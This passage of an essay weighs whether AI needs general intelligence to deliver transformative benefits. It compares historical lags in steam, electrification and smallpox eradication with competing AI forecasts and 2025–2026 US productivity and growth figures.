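Vaccination took about 180 years to eradicate smallpox. Edward Jenner tested the vaccine in 1796, but the disease still killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified eradication campaign, using freeze-dried vaccine that withstood heat and teams who traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural case occurred ten years later, in 1977.

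### Who did the adapting?

People had to work out how to use each of these technologies. They designed the boilers, rearranged the factories, bred the wheat and traced the smallpox cases. Supporters of AGI can therefore argue that each transformation depended on human general intelligence, and that the supply of people who could do this work limited its pace.

This objection leaves the claim that general intelligence is necessary with little support. If people can turn an ammonia reactor into food for billions, a machine does not need general intelligence to bring a transformative benefit. Some future benefit might still be too complex for people to achieve with any set of tools, but the historical record gives no reason to expect this. The claim about speed has much more support, since the largest effects came roughly 40 to 180 years after the original inventions.

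A general AI would have shortened some of these delays more than others. It might have helped a lot with steam, because engineers took decades to understand why high pressure saved coal. It would have helped less with electrification, because engineers knew what to do roughly twenty years before most factories did it. The smallpox campaign mainly lacked money, organisation and agreement between governments, and it shows that people can sometimes end a long delay themselves.

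Defenders of narrow tools can reply that waiting decades is acceptable, as Tegmark does when he says that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting for. Smallpox shows how many people can die during such a wait. Whether the wait is justified also depends on how dangerous the faster route is.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that AI could be as transformative as electricity or the internet, which they also count as normal technologies. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

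Narayanan's slides on the essay separate invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built around it is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to take advantage of it. Tests of a model measure only the first stage, so they can't show whether products built on it are useful. Similarly, a test of an electric motor in 1890 would have revealed little about the factories of the 1920s.

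Others expect AI to do the adapting itself. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay amid forecasts like those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine AI that automates AI research and then helps to build and run a robot economy within a few years. Amodei's much more hopeful forecast also relies on AI that can plan and direct the work.

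Unlike an electric motor, a general AI could in principle redesign a factory and give the new design to every company at once. With motors, each company needed engineers to do the redesign. A general AI could also run new companies, which would have no old equipment to protect. This might matter more than persuading old companies to change, since new factories were among the first to be organised around electric power. But a new drug company would still need patients for its trials and approval for its drugs, however capable its AI was.

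Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, now put more emphasis on changing institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise both people who assume superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They accept that clinical trials are a bottleneck in medicine, but ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and how regulators might work differently. Like Javorsky's proposals, such reforms would help both narrow and general AI.

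They also report that AI agents failed an early test of open-ended research, in which expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Adapting a hospital or a factory is also open-ended work, so the result is some evidence that AI won't do it soon. But a new model could overturn that result within months, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

### Productivity figures to late 2026

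If AI were already transforming the economy, workers should be producing much more per hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports a 2.1% increase from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, close to the average of 1.9% a year since 1988 that Erdil and Barnett used. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but single quarters vary a lot. The rate in manufacturing was only 0.3%, compared with about 5% a year in the 1920s.

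Economic growth looks stronger. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government raised its first estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%. The revision will probably also raise the productivity figures a little. But much of AI's visible effect on growth comes from companies building it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4%. Spending on data centres adds to GDP before anyone has done anything useful with them, though some of it goes on imported chips, which GDP excludes.

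The figures therefore show no tenfold acceleration so far, or even a surge like the one in the 1920s. They also can't separate AI's contribution from everything else that affects output per hour, so AI may account for part of the 2.1% or very little of it. And they would leave out much of what people hope for from AI. A drug that a program designed this year may not reach patients until the 2030s, and much of its value will be in longer lives, which GDP does not count.

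Steam's contribution to productivity growth was just as hard to see in 1830, so ordinary productivity growth in 2026 is only weak evidence that AI's effects will stay small. It is also not evidence that a surge is coming, because a technology that would never matter much would look the same at this stage.
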